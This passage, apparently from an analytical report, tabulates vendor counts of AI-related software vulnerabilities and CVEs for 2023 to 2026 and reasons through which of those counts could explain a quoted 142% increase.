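| Google | Flaws in AI software | Under 576 (2025) | Over 1,500 (January–August 2026) | Over 160% |
| Kaspersky | Flaws in AI services | About 94 (last quarter of 2025) | 935 (second quarter of 2026) | About 900% |
| Trend Micro | AI-related CVEs | About 1,580 (2024) | 2,130 (2025) | 34.6% |
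| Wallarm | AI-related CVEs | About 39 (2023) | 439 (2024) | 1,025% |
| HackerOne | Reports of AI vulnerabilities | Not given | Not given | 210% |

### Which counts could produce 142%

None of these counts gives exactly 142%. Google's count of flaws in AI software is the best candidate because it fits the wording and comes close to the number. A 142% rise from 2025 to 2026 would split the 2,076 flaws into about 607 and 1,469, but Google counted under 576 in 2025 and over 1,500 in 2026. Someone who used similar data but stopped counting a few weeks before the end of August could have arrived at 142%. The figure would then compare a full year with less than eight months, so it would understate the growth in the monthly rate.

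The 142% figure may instead describe the rise in total disclosures, in which case the label "AI-related" is wrong. Monthly disclosures were 113% higher in August than in January, and a month with about 12,200 would bring the increase to 142%. CISA's figures make this explanation less likely, since a total of 96,000 for the year would leave only about 9,000 a month after late September.

The number of exploited n-days also rose by a similar amount. Subtracting Google's averages for zero-days from its averages for all exploited flaws leaves about 2.6 n-days a month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026, an increase of roughly 150%. The averages are rounded, so the true increase could easily be 142%. Someone might have called these flaws AI-related because Google suggested that AI was helping attackers exploit them.

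With so many counts and so many ways to compare them, a few results near 142% are likely by chance, so a close match is weak evidence of where the figure came from. Google's figures are safer to quote because their periods and starting numbers are public. In those figures, disclosures rose by 113% between January and August, and attackers exploited about 67% more vulnerabilities a month than in 2025.
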